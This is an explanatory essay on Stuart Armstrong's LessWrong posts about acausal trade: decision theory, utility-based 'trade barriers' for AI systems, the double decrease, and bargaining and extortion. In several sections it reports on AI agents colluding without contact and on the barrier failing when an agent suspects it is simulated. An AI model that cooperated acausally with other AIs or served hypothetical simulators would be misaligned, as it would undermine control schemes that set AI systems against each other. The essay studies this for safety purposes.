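# Stuart Armstrong's 2017 series on acausal trade

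## Trade without contact, and Armstrong's first attempt to prevent it in 2015

Acausal trade is cooperation between agents that cannot contact or affect each other. Each agent does something the other wants because it predicts that the other will do the same in return. The two might live so far apart that no signal could ever pass between them, and each may have no direct evidence that the other exists. The idea belongs to decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose, and much of the writing about it has appeared on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence.

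In May and June 2017, Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the University of Oxford, published eight short posts on LessWrong in which he modeled acausal trade with simple mathematics and examined when it would shrink or fail. He first approached the subject in March 2015, when he proposed a change to the goals of certain AI systems that would stop them from trading acausally. The proposal depends on an older dispute about whether a rational agent would ever cooperate with a partner it cannot influence.

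### A prisoner's dilemma against a copy

In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) describe a version in which an agent plays against her perfect psychological twin. The two are in separate rooms and cannot communicate, and each knows that the other reasons exactly as she does. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing.

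Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that an agent should choose by what its act causes. An agent who follows it defects here, because her choice has no effect on her twin's and defecting earns her an extra $1,000 whatever the twin does. The twin reasons the same way, so both leave with $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares instead propose functional decision theory (FDT), on which an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anything runs or predicts that procedure. An FDT agent recognizes that the same reasoning will settle both choices. She gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect, so she cooperates. A follower of evidential decision theory, who picks the act that would be the best news about the world, also cooperates.

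Cooperating can be the better choice even when the match between the players is far from perfect. Suppose they choose alike with probability q, and the agent takes this into account. Cooperating is then worth $1,000,000 × q on average, and defecting is worth $1,000 × q + $1,001,000 × (1 − q), so cooperating is worth more when q is above 50.05%. The threshold is this low because the extra $1,000 from defecting is tiny compared with the gain from mutual cooperation. With less generous payoffs, the players would have to resemble each other more.

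Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, replaces the twin with a predictor. An agent can take only an opaque box, or take both it and a transparent box that holds $1,000. The predictor, who is right 99% of the time, has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if and only if she expected the agent to take only that box. CDT agents take both boxes, because their choice can't change what is already inside, and usually get $1,000, while FDT agents take only the opaque box and usually get $1,000,000.

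The philosopher David Lewis pointed out in 1979 that the twin dilemma is a Newcomb problem for each player. For acausal trade, Newcomb's predictor is a more useful example than the twin, because she has an accurate model of the agent without being a copy of it. A distant trading partner could have such a model too.

The case for CDT is serious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that cooperating with a twin is a sign that the twin cooperates but does not cause it, and that a good decision aims at good outcomes rather than signs of them. Causal decision theorists answer the complaint that people who take one box end up richer by saying that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. Some add that a person might sensibly cultivate a disposition to take one box, although the act remains irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor responds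 only to the act she foresees, not to how the agent arrives at it, so anyone can collect the million by predictably leaving the $1,000. They also admit a gap in their own theory, FDT. An FDT agent has to ask what would follow if a fixed mathematical procedure gave an output that it does not give, and nobody has a satisfactory account of how to reason about that.

Armstrong did not try to settle the dispute over decision theories, but an agent's decision theory determines whether it can take part in acausal trade. An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) gives nothing to a partner it cannot influence, and a partner that foresees this gives it nothing either.

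### Expecting partners that nobody can observe

The twin dilemma stipulates that the agent knows about her twin, but a trader in the wider universe has to infer that partners exist. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, starts from the premise that the universe is probably very large or infinite. It would then contain vast numbers of civilisations in causally disconnected regions, which cannot affect or send information to each other. Some of these civilisations are likely to include agents so similar to humans that what humans choose is evidence about what those agents choose.

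Similarity helps an agent predict a stranger, but the LessWrong wiki's entry *Acausal Trade* (last edited in 2025) describes ways that rely on it less. The agent might know or guess the other's source code, or simulate the other agent. Or it might know only that the other is a powerful optimiser with a certain utility function (a rule that assigns each state of the world a number for how much an agent values it), and work out what such an optimiser would do. A superintelligence could also reason that other superintelligences tend to arise, because intelligence is useful for almost any goal.

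None of this requires a causal link. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two working calculators on different sides of the universe, built by species that discovered arithmetic independently. Both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, so anyone who reads one display knows what the other shows. Similarly, two species could independently develop and adopt the same decision theory.

The partners also need something to exchange. In the wiki's toy example, one agent's goal depends mostly on time and another's mostly on space. If the first agent is in a universe with plenty of space and little time, it can do almost nothing for its own goal but a great deal for the other agent's. It gives up little by helping, and it gains if an agent with the opposite problem, in a universe with plenty of time, acts on the same reasoning. This assumes that each agent cares about what happens in places it will never reach. According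 to the wiki, people already care in this way about the suffering of strangers in distant countries, and even of the long dead.

If its partner predicts well, such an agent can't gain by letting the partner commit to helping and then keeping everything for itself at the last moment. The partner sees no commitment and relies on a prediction of what the agent will finally do, and a good prediction includes any last-minute change of mind. If the partner expects the agent to back out, it offers nothing. The common objection that the agent could cheat is therefore weaker the better the partner predicts. If the partner's forecast would be the same whether the agent helped or cheated, the agent loses nothing by cheating and the objection stands.

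### The game of Clippy and Stapley

Armstrong had a practical interest in acausal trade in 2015, because several of his ideas for controlling AI systems relied on setting the systems against each other or against hypothetical rivals, and acausal trade could lead such rivals to cooperate. In *Acausal trade barriers* (2015), he admitted he was "still quite confused by acausal trade" and replaced it with a kind of problem he understood better.

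That problem came from his own earlier work. In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2011) studied agents that may have copies elsewhere and cannot tell which copy they are. He calls a restriction on the joint decisions two agents could reach a "linking", and a linking is self-confirming if both agents make it true by believing it. "We will decide alike" is self-confirming in a prisoner's dilemma between identical agents, because each compares mutual cooperation with mutual defection, prefers cooperation, and so decides like the other. "We will decide differently" is not, because two identical agents who believed it would still decide alike. An agent that follows anthropic decision theory adopts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do likewise, and then maximises its expected utility given that linking.

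The 2015 game has two AI agents of this kind, Clippy and Stapley, with no causal connection between them. Clippy's utility, p, increases by one for each paperclip, and Stapley's utility, s, increases by one for each staple. Each agent can cooperate by making 10 of the item the other values, or defect by making 1 of the item it values itself. The agents are identical apart from their locations and utility functions, and both know all these facts.

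Because Clippy and Stapley reason identically, each treats "both cooperate" and "both defect" as the only possible outcomes. They cooperate because this gives Clippy 10 paperclips and Stapley 10 staples, while defecting would give them 1 each. A CDT agent in Clippy's position would defect, since making its own paperclip adds one to the total whatever Stapley does. The symmetry also avoids a problem Armstrong had noted in the earlier paper, which is that agents that differ can disagree about who should get most of the gains and then have to negotiate.

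### The barrier

Armstrong then looked for a trade barrier, a change to an agent's utility function that removes its reason to trade acausally. He supposed that an almost certain event X switches Clippy on, and that Clippy never runs if X fails to happen (written ¬X). A similar event Y switches Stapley on. Since both events are almost certain, adding them to the scenario doesn't change the agents' original calculation.

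He next replaced Clippy's utility p with

p' = p − E(p|¬X)

where E(p|¬X) is the number of paperclips to expect if Clippy never starts. Stapley's utility gets the matching change, s' = s − E(s|¬Y).

Under mutual cooperation, Stapley makes 10 paperclips, so p = 10. If X had failed, Stapley could not have known that Clippy never started, so it would still have cooperated and made 10 paperclips. The expected number without Clippy is therefore about 10, and p' is about 10 − 10 = 0. Under mutual defection, Clippy makes one paperclip, so p = 1. Nobody would have made that paperclip without Clippy, so p' = 1 − 0 = 1. Clippy now prefers mutual defection, Stapley reaches the same conclusion about staples, and both defect.

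Armstrong needed only those two outcomes. Filling in the mixed ones makes it easier to see what the formula does.

| Clippy | Stapley | Paperclips (p) | Paperclips expected if Clippy never starts | p' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Defects | Defects | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every row p' equals the number of paperclips that Clippy makes itself. Stapley's gift cancels out because Stapley would have made those paperclips even if Clippy had never been switched on. An agent with this utility function counts only the difference that its own activation makes. The barrier depends on the partner not knowing whether the agent is on. If Stapley could check whether Clippy was running, and made paperclips only in that case, the subtraction would no longer cancel the gift. In 2017 Armstrong addressed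 one case of this by extending the barrier to agents that might be living in a simulation.

### The commenters' objections

One reader commented under *Acausal trade barriers* that the result was empty, because Armstrong had written utility functions that gave 10 for cooperation and then changed them to give 0, so the agents stopped cooperating. Armstrong answered that he had not removed the 10 by hand. The formula removes whatever the agent gains from acausal trade and leaves what it gains by direct action. When the reader asked whether this made the result tautologically true, Armstrong replied that all of mathematics is. The reader is right that the conclusion follows from the definition, but the formula is useful because nobody has to make the change by hand. If Stapley's gift had been 500 paperclips instead of 10, the same formula would have cancelled it, so a designer can install the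 barrier without knowing what deals the agent would otherwise make.

Others doubted that X had a clear definition. One commenter summarised the barrier as a switch from valuing paperclips to valuing one's own positive impact on paperclips. Armstrong accepted the summary and added that his version avoids having to define "I". A critic responded that this only moved the difficulty, because X is the event of Clippy's activation and somebody still has to define Clippy. Armstrong thought events were much easier to define than identity. When questioned further, he suggested that ¬X could be the very unlikely event that someone presses the start button and the AI fails to turn on as a result. That seems good enough for one machine with one switch, but it is harder to see what the event would be for a program that runs in many copies, or that another program might later rebuild from its description.

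The critic also feared that an agent valuing only its own impact might replace every other paperclip maker with its own subagents to take credit for their output. Armstrong believed that his setup avoided this, and he was right, because the formula already subtracts whatever the other makers would have produced if Clippy had never started. Clippy therefore gains nothing by taking over their work unless it makes more paperclips than they would have.

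Armstrong answered the complaint that real agents would never be as symmetric as these two by saying that he had assumed symmetry only to get a trade he could model. He had then prevented the trade without removing the symmetry, which suggested to him that the method would work in general, though this extrapolates from a single game. Another commenter asked whether the barrier simply makes an agent behave as if it followed CDT, which it does in this game. The reply was that CDT is not stable, whereas the barrier could be fitted to a decision theory that is. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that a CDT agent that could rewrite itself would stop using CDT for future Newcomb-like problems. A designer who relied on CDT to prevent trade could therefore find that the agent had discarded it.

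### Damage to the whole network

On 12 March 2015, a day after publishing the barrier, Armstrong asked in a follow-up post whether he had imposed heavy tariffs on the entire trade network, meaning all the agents that expect one another to take part in acausal trade. He had vaguely assumed that every agent might eventually become an acausal trader. If a barrier can stop particular agents from trading, there may be far fewer traders than he had thought. Each remaining trader should then expect fewer partners and offer less. It should also expect the others to offer less for the same reason, which makes trade even less attractive.

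Readers were not alarmed. One thought that little such trade was happening and that the post would hardly change most people's estimates. The same reader suggested that understanding better what other agents might do could even increase trade for a while, but that in the long run everyone would work everything out and the post would have no effect. Another doubted that anyone yet had the mutual knowledge that serious acausal trade requires, and Armstrong conceded that this might be true.

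Barriers may also spread slowly, because an agent that values trade would not choose one for itself. Judged by its original utility function, Clippy is worse off with the barrier, ending up with 1 paperclip when it could have had 10. Someone else has to impose the barrier, and the damage depends on how many makers of agents would want to. Armstrong had offered the worry as an amusing thought, without numbers. In 2017 he added the numbers and called the compounding loss the "double decrease".

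## The 2017 model: uncertain partners and how much each gives

In Armstrong's 2017 model, agents are unsure whether their partners exist, and they choose how much to give. In the simpler example of Clippy and Stapley, each agent knew that the other existed and had to choose between one large gift and none.

The eight posts are all titled *Acausal Trade*, with different subtitles. Armstrong wrote that he had "never really understood acausal trade" and wanted to analyse the idea until he could, hoping that readers would then understand it too. In the first post he described a model, and in the next three he used it to work out how much agents would give and what sort of deal they would accept. In the remaining four he discussed trade barriers, which goals are easy to trade with, and unusual agents, and gave a conclusion.

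### Agents in separate rooms

The model has N rooms, which stand for causally disconnected parts of the universe. An agent in room i exists with probability p_i and tries to maximise its utility function, u_i. It can act only in its own room, but it can give up some of its own utility to raise another agent's. No agent is sure that the others exist, and agents may not know how many rooms there are or what the others value.

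Armstrong listed several things he would leave out, including the case where N is infinite. Nobody knows how to rank outcomes spread over infinitely many disconnected regions, so he assumed N was finite, though possibly very large.

He also set aside the problem of comparing one agent's utility with another's, and with it the bargaining over who gets how much. The units of a utility function are normally arbitrary. Clippy would make the same choices if its utility rose by one for every thousand paperclips instead of for each paperclip, but a deal that gave Clippy and Stapley one unit each would then give Clippy a thousand paperclips instead of one. Armstrong took the units as given, and in his model a fair deal brings both agents the same benefit, each measured by its own utility function.

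The last omission is the pre-existence deal, a hypothetical agreement among all possible agents, made before any of them knows whether it will exist. Armstrong assumed that an agent that maximises u_1 has no duty to raise u_2 just because it might have turned out to be a u_2-maximiser, and that it helps other agents only to get something back. He warned that dropping this assumption could radically change acausal trade, perhaps reducing it to every agent maximising one universal utility function.

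### The double decrease

The simplest case has two agents, both certain to exist. Each loses little of its own utility when it starts raising the other's, but loses more with each further increase. Armstrong supposed that an agent that has already raised the other's utility by x loses x of its own per unit of further increase, which is its marginal cost. Summing this from 0 to a gives a total loss of a²/2 for raising the other's utility by a. Treutlein describes the same curve in terms of diminishing returns. An agent that spends r on its partner raises the partner's utility by √(2r), so it must spend four times as much to give twice as much.

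Suppose both agents follow functional decision theory (FDT), know all these facts and divide the gains equally. Each can then treat its choice of a as settling the other's choice too. If both give a, each receives a and loses a²/2, for a net gain of a − a²/2. This is largest when a = 1, where a slight increase in a would add as much to each agent's loss as to what it receives. Each agent then receives 1, loses 1/2 and ends up 1/2 better off.

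Now suppose each agent exists only with probability q. (Armstrong switched from the letter p to q for these probabilities.) An agent deciding how much to give knows that it exists, but thinks its partner exists only with probability q. If it gives an amount a, it loses a²/2 whether or not the partner exists, and receives a in return only if the partner does. Its expected gain is therefore qa − a²/2, which is largest when a = q. Each agent gives q, loses q²/2 by giving, and expects to receive q × q = q², so its expected net gain is q²/2.

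| Probability that the partner exists (q) | Each agent gives | Cost | Expected return | Expected net gain | Net gain if both gave 1 regardless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.005 | −0.4 |

When the partner becomes ten times less likely to exist, the expected gain falls by a factor of a hundred, an effect called the double decrease. One factor of ten comes from the lower chance that there is a partner to give anything. The other arises because the partner is just as unsure that the agent exists, so a partner that does exist gives a tenth as much.

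The agents can't avoid this by agreeing to be generous. The last column of the table shows the result if both gave 1 whatever the value of q. Each would expect to gain q − 1/2, which is (1 − q)²/2 less than q²/2. The generous policy is therefore never better, and when q is below 1/2 it is worse than not trading.

FDT agents compare only the cases in which both give the same amount, and a gift of q is the best of these. They therefore stop reducing their gifts at q, whereas CDT agents would continue down to zero.

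Even if a possible partner exists, it might have the wrong utility function, defect, or fail to agree on terms. In Armstrong's view, any such problem weakens trade more than proportionally, as long as it lowers the number of partners that agents on both sides expect. Likewise, a network that becomes more reliable gains more than proportionally. Armstrong added that the argument holds under different theories of how an agent should reason from the fact of its own existence, because the double decrease concerns what happens when q changes, and the theories may disagree only about the right value of q.

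The exact square relationship depends on the cost curve, which Armstrong chose for illustration. On his curve the first small gift costs almost nothing, so some trade survives however unlikely the partner is. If the marginal cost were instead 0.2 + x, each agent would give q − 0.2 and expect to gain (q − 0.2)²/2. The expected gain would be 0.32 with a partner who is certain to exist and 0.045 when q is 0.5, a steeper fall than on Armstrong's curve. There would be no trade when q is 0.2 or less. A different curve could also make the fall gentler, as Treutlein later found.

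### More than two traders

Armstrong's example varies the probability that a single possible partner exists. In a comment under the post, he considered a network whose members all certainly exist. With three agents, each gives 1 to each of the other two and loses 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 by doing so. It receives 1 from each of them, so its net gain is 1, twice what it would gain with a single partner. Similarly, an agent with n certain partners gains n/2. If half of the partners disappear, the gain only halves, so there is no double decrease.

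This holds only if helping one partner does nothing for another. Armstrong expected that an agent would usually give up less by raising two other utilities together than by raising them separately, so he concluded that such synergies would bring back the double decrease. He gave no formula, but an extreme case shows why he was right. Suppose an agent can raise every partner's utility by x with a single effort that takes x²/2 from its own. An agent with n partners then receives nx and gives up x²/2, so the best choice is x = n and the gain is n²/2. The gain is 50 with ten partners but only 12.5 with five. Each agent puts in less effort when it has fewer partners to help, so an agent that loses some partners also receives less from each one that remains.

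Without synergies, an agent gains less from many doubtful partners than from a few certain ones, even when the expected number of real partners is the same. Combining the two results, an agent with n possible partners, each of which exists with probability q, expects to gain nq²/2. Ten certain partners give a gain of 5, while a hundred possible partners at q = 0.1 give an expected gain of only 0.5, though ten are expected to exist in both cases. The agent has to spread small gifts over a hundred candidates, about ninety of whom don't exist, and the ten or so who do spread their gifts just as thinly. The agent would need a thousand such candidates to expect a gain of 5.

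These sums also require that giving to one partner never increases the utility an agent loses by giving to another. An agent with a hundred certain partners would give up 50 units of its own utility and receive 100. If its resources ran out before that point, the gain would grow more slowly than the number of partners.

### Whose existence counts

So far the two agents have been equally likely to exist, which makes an equal exchange the obvious deal. In his post on full decision algorithms, Armstrong admitted that this description was incomplete and considered agents with different chances of existing. In this version, agent 1 exists with probability q1, agent 2 with probability q2, and both with probability q12. The two events need not be independent. He worked out how much each agent would give under several rules for weighing one agent's utility against the other's.

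He began with the pre-existence deal that he had set aside in the opening post. In this thought experiment, a disembodied soul represents each utility function, and the souls negotiate before the universe begins. Armstrong compared this to the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, in which people choose the rules of a society without knowing their own place in it. The souls could agree to give both utilities equal weight, so that every agent maximises u1 + u2. But then an agent with almost no chance of existing would count as much as one nearly certain to exist, while an agent with zero chance would presumably not count at all. To avoid this jump, Armstrong preferred to weight each utility by its agent's probability of existing, so that every agent maximises q1·u1 + q2·u2.

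Under this rule, agent 1 multiplies its own losses by q1 and agent 2's gains by q2. Agent 1 keeps giving until its marginal cost reaches q2/q1, and agent 2 keeps giving until its marginal cost reaches q1/q2. If the two agents are equally likely, both ratios equal 1, however small the probabilities are. With the earlier cost curve, each agent then gives 1, so there is no double decrease.

Giving 1 regardless is a bad policy for an agent that already exists, but it benefits the souls. A soul that represents paperclips cares about paperclips whether or not Clippy ever exists. It receives 1 with probability q and loses 1/2 with probability q, for an expected net gain of q/2. That gain shrinks as q falls but never becomes a loss.

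Armstrong nevertheless rejected such deals, arguing in *Acausal Trade* that an agent that already exists gains nothing by joining one. He therefore changed the rule to count a utility only if its agent exists at some point in the universe. He multiplied each u_i by a variable that is 1 if agent i exists and 0 if it does not, and had the agents maximise the sum of the results. This removes the jump without any further weighting, because an agent that is very unlikely to exist adds very little to the expected sum.

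Agent 1 knows it exists, so it counts its own utility in full. It discounts gains to agent 2 by q12/q1, the probability that agent 2 exists given that agent 1 does, and gives until the utility it loses per extra unit given reaches that probability. Agent 2 does the same with q12/q2. When the agents are independent and equally likely to exist, both ratios equal q, which reproduces the original double decrease.

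Under this rule, how much the agents give depends on how likely each is to exist given that the other does, which can differ greatly from its overall probability of existing. If the two agents can never both exist, q12 is zero and neither gives anything. If each has a one in ten chance of existing but they always appear together, q12 is also 0.1 and each can be certain that the other exists, so they trade as fully as if both had been certain to exist from the start.

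Armstrong's third rule combines the other two by counting only agents that exist and weighting each by its probability. Agent 1 gives until its marginal cost reaches q2·q12/q1², and agent 2 until its marginal cost reaches q1·q12/q2². The double decrease occurs here too, and the extra weighting favours the agent more likely to exist.

### Agents that join only if they gain

Armstrong gave no numerical example of these rules, but his cost curve makes one easy to construct. Suppose agent 1 exists with probability 0.8 and agent 2 with probability 0.4, independently, so both exist with probability 0.32. If agent 1 exists, it assigns probability 0.4 to agent 2 existing. If agent 2 exists, it assigns probability 0.8 to agent 1 existing. The table shows each agent's expected net gain, given that it exists.

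| Rule | Agent 1 gives | Agent 2 gives | Agent 1's net gain | Agent 2's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-existence deal | q2/q1 = 0.5 | q1/q2 = 2 | 0.675 | −1.6 |
| Only existing agents count | q12/q1 = 0.4 | q12/q2 = 0.8 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Only existing agents count, weighted by probability | q2·q12/q1² = 0.2 | q1·q12/q2² = 1.6 | 0.62 | −1.12 |

Under the pre-existence deal, for example, agent 2 gives 2 and loses 2²/2 = 2 by doing so. It receives 0.5 with probability 0.8, or 0.4 on average, so its expected net loss is 1.6. Agent 1 loses 0.125 by giving 0.5 and receives 2 with probability 0.4, or 0.8 on average, so its expected net gain is 0.675.

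Agent 2, the less likely agent, does badly under all three rules. When only existing agents count, it gives more than agent 1 because its partner is more likely to exist. With this cost curve, an agent gains under that rule only if it is more than half as likely to exist as its partner. Agent 2 is exactly half as likely, so it neither gains nor loses. Weighting by probability leaves it worse off, because both agents then put more weight on agent 1's utility.

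Joining too late only partly explains Agent 2's loss under the pre-existence deal. Before the universe begins, its soul would expect to receive 0.5 with probability 0.8 and give up 2 with probability 0.4, a net loss of 0.4. A soul that insisted on gaining from the deal would therefore have refused it.

Armstrong thought some agents would take this attitude and join a network only if they gained from it, given the other agents it contains or might contain. For such an agent, the disagreement point (the outcome each party gets if no deal is reached) is no trade. Agent 2 would reject two of the three rules in the table and have no reason to accept the third. Agent 1 would then lose its gain too, since a partner that refuses to trade gives it nothing.

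In a larger network, refusals of this kind make the double decrease worse. An agent that might have accepted a loss to follow a common rule now stays out. Any given candidate is then less likely to trade with the remaining members, so those members give less.

A good deal can be available even when an agent refuses. If agent 1 gave 0.5 and agent 2 gave 0.7, agent 1 would expect to receive 0.28 and lose 0.125, while agent 2 would expect to receive 0.4 and lose 0.245. Each would gain 0.155, which meets the standard of equal benefit Armstrong set in his opening post. Many other pairs of gifts would also leave both agents better off, some favouring agent 1 and others agent 2.

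Agents in ordinary trade could settle on a deal by making offers. In acausal trade, each agent has to work out alone which deal the other will choose, and the two may have different ideas of what is fair. Armstrong noted that different methods of reaching a deal give quite different results, but he did not try to predict which deal the agents would reach. He expected any extra difficulty in agreeing to make the network smaller.

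## The 2017 limits: why trade may shrink or never start

In Armstrong's model, agents give little to partners who probably don't exist. A pre-existence deal would remove that limit, because every possible agent would owe the others help, however unlikely they were to exist. Armstrong gives his full argument against such deals in the third post.

### Insurance that comes too late

The argument relies on the counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, a predictor that never lies, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The agent first hears of the game when Omega explains the rules and announces that the coin landed tails. The game will never be repeated, so paying gains the agent nothing.

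Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 on average, while refusing is worth nothing. An agent that knew about the game in advance would want to commit to paying, for instance by signing a contract to forfeit $1,000 if it refused. Even with a biased coin, the commitment would be worth making as long as the chance of heads was above about 1%, but that chance drops to zero once the agent knows the coin landed tails.

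According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, both causal and evidential decision theory recommend keeping the money at that point. Updateless decision theory recommends paying, because it picks the policy that looked best before the agent observed anything.

Armstrong agreed that an agent should commit in advance to paying, but only because it profits by doing so, which is also why a CDT agent rewrites itself before it meets Newcomb's predictor. An agent that first thinks about the mugging when Omega announces tails can no longer profit, and Armstrong saw no reason for it to pay. *Acausal Trade* replaces the coin with the fact that 17 × 19 = 323. The agent could commit itself to paying before it works out the product, but Armstrong thought it should obviously do the multiplication first.

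Most agents can avoid this trap by committing early, but no agent can commit before it exists. Suppose Omega tells someone that there was a 50% chance they would have been born with completely different values that they find stupid. If the two possible people could have negotiated beforehand, each might have promised to serve both sets of values. But the person who was born gains nothing by keeping such a promise, and never had a chance to gain by making it. Armstrong compared the deal to insurance against never existing, which always comes too late because anyone able to buy it already knows they don't need it.

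Armstrong argued that an FDT agent that had not accepted the deal would never want to change its mind, since changing would gain it nothing. He was answering the suggestion that an ideal FDT agent should accept anyway, for some more abstract reason. Humans are not ideal FDT agents, so they are free to decline and to build AI systems that decline. This argument shows that an agent outside the deal has no reason to join, but not that an agent inside is making a mistake. An agent built from the start to judge policies by how they looked before it existed would see no reason to leave. In his concluding post, Armstrong still called pre-existence deals "a possible option", but he asked how the agents could share a starting estimate of who might exist, and how hard they would have to work to exclude logically impossible agents.

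Armstrong also allowed for cases in which an existing agent would profit after all:

- A large network of agents might already honour the deal and enforce it against others. Joining could then be worthwhile simply to avoid the penalty.
- The agent might be a simulation that someone is running before the real agent exists. The simulation can still gain from the deal, so an agent that can't tell which of the two it is may gain by agreeing.
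- Worlds in which the agent never existed might be real, as the philosophical view called modal realism holds, and the agent might care what happens in them. Armstrong regarded this as ordinary acausal trade, because such a world is no different in principle from a disconnected part of our own.

A later post, *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023), reaches a similar view of the mugging. An agent "born into" the problem gets no reason to pay from the wish to commit in advance, but caring about other worlds or suspecting a simulation can provide one. Suspecting a simulation isn't always enough, because Omega could simulate a version of a paperclip maximiser that wants staples instead, and a CDT agent in that simulation would have no wish to help the original. Caring about other possible worlds doesn't help with the multiplication example, because 17 × 19 is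 323 in every possible world.

### Values that are easy to trade with

Without pre-existence deals, an agent has to find partners whose values it can serve at little loss to its own. Armstrong admitted that his model's neat formula for this loss was unrealistic, and he considered which features of a utility function make trade easy or difficult.

Trade is easiest when two values hardly compete. If one agent likes staples and another likes green objects, both can make green staples, and neither gives up much. But two values can each fit well with a third and still conflict with each other. A staple can be green or blue, but making it greener makes it less blue. Armstrong thought there might be whole families of compatible values that agents could maximise as a package.

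An agent with popular values has more partners, and because of the double decrease each partner also gives it more. Simple values have an advantage too, since a distant agent must work out that a value exists before it can serve it. But some simple values are impossible to serve from a distance. Armstrong's example is a utility function that counts the nodes in a network where every node stores the name of every other. A distant partner could build a second network, but its nodes would not have the names of the nodes in the first, so the two could not count as one larger network.

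An agent that wants the largest possible total of something is easy to trade with, because anyone anywhere can make more of it, but an agent that wants a high average is almost impossible to trade with. Suppose ten people have a wellbeing of 9 each and a distant partner creates ten more with a wellbeing of 7. This helps the first agent by raising the total from 90 to 160, but harms the second by lowering the average from 9 to 8.

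Many values lie between these extremes because they have diminishing returns. An agent that wants many different flourishing humans gains nothing from exact copies, which become likely once the number of humans is very large. Diminishing returns also change how an agent should treat uncertainty about its partners. An agent that values the total equally per unit is indifferent between one certain partner who makes one unit of something and a 1% chance of a hundred such partners. If its utility is instead the square root of the total, the certain partner is worth 1 and the gamble only 0.1. Such an agent therefore finds a universe much less attractive if it probably contains no partners but might contain a great many.

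### Threats and ideas of fairness

Blue and green maximisers compete for materials, but neither minds the other's colour. An agent that wants more green and one that wants less green are worse placed to trade. Armstrong called two utility functions opposed if each agent would rather its partner maximised nothing than any mixture of their two utility functions. Such agents may be able to offer each other only restraint.

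Two utility functions can be opposed only if at least one has what Armstrong called a negative side, meaning that someone in a causally disconnected place can lower its value. A negative side also exposes an agent to extortion. If an agent hates suffering wherever it occurs, a distant agent can threaten to create some. Clippy is much harder to threaten, though it could still end up with a bad bargain. A distant agent can do little worse than make no paperclips, which is what Clippy would expect without a deal anyway.

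Extortion and hard bargaining are harder to tell apart than they seem. Armstrong explains in *Extortion and trade negotiations* that bargainers also threaten each other, by offering to walk away. A threat becomes extortion when carrying it out would leave the victim worse off than the default, the outcome if nobody had made a threat. But people often disagree about what the default is. If one person has all the water and another all the food, both die unless they trade, yet it seems odd to treat two deaths as the default when neither would let that happen. Armstrong notes that norms often settle the matter in practice. Agents that have never been in contact have no shared history to give them such norms, so each would have to guess what the other regards as a threat.

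The agents might also have different ideas of a fair deal. Armstrong suggested they could use something like the method in Scott Garrabrant's *Cooperative Oracles* (2017). Each agent has a set of outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited. From the outcomes acceptable to everyone, the method selects one that cannot be improved for any agent without making another worse off.

In one of Garrabrant's examples, two players in a prisoner's dilemma would get 1 each if both cooperated and 0 each if both defected. Each believes that it deserves 1.1 and the other only 0.8. A player will accept less than 1.1, but only if the other's share falls below 0.8 by at least a tenth of that player's shortfall. The best outcome both accept gives each about 0.77. They lose nearly a quarter of the possible gain because they disagree, but still do much better than if they had refused to deal. Armstrong expected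 agents with the broadest ideas of fairness to join the largest networks, though they would probably profit less from each partner.

### The unusual agent

A distant partner can only estimate what kinds of agents exist. It might know how often life evolves and run simulations, but it has no information about any particular agent. An agent with rare values therefore can't tell the rest of the universe that it exists and wants to trade.

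An agent's own existence is some evidence that agents of its kind are common. But as Armstrong pointed out in the post on unusual agents in *Acausal Trade*, only agents of that kind have this evidence, so they can expect to trade mostly with one another. An agent may know which partners would suit it best and know that those partners consider its kind too rare to be worth trading with.

An agent that reasons unusually also has less reason to cooperate. Armstrong imagined a very large number of humans with the same utility function, one of whom is chosen to decide for all of them how to use humanity's resources. By coincidence, that person's reasoning has no connection with the others'. Distant agents base their gifts on what humanity would probably do, and this person's decision hardly affects that probability.

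Suppose humanity's decision-maker is picked at random from a thousand candidates, all but one of whom would cooperate. Under the 2017 model's cost curve, a distant agent that is certain humanity exists gives 0.999 instead of 1, because it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting nothing back. If the exception is chosen and gives nothing, humanity keeps the whole 0.999. If all thousand had been cooperators, humanity would have received 1 and given up 0.5, for a net gain of 0.5. An exception whose values also differ from other humans' has even less reason to cooperate, since distant agents are sending gifts that suit everyone else.

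Only agents whose reasoning really is rare could use this loophole. A community can't plan to benefit by appointing an unusual decision-maker, because distant agents would then expect one. Someone who defects because they find Armstrong's argument convincing isn't unusual if most people in their position would find it convincing too. Armstrong still thought there might be no acausal trade at all if every agent were unusual enough and their values different enough.

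### Barriers for agents that may be simulated

Some agents may not trade because their designers built in a barrier against it. The 2015 barrier made an agent value only what its own activation added. It relied on distant partners being unable to see whether the agent was on.

In the 2017 post on trade barriers, Armstrong identified a case in which the barrier fails. If the agent is living in a simulation, whoever runs the simulation can see it switched on and reward it for what it then does. This gives the agent a reason to serve the simulators' preferences, and the barrier doesn't remove that reason because the rewards depend on the agent being on. An agent in the real world that merely suspects it is simulated may act the same way. It would then be doing favours for simulators who might exist in some disconnected place, which amounts to acausal trade.

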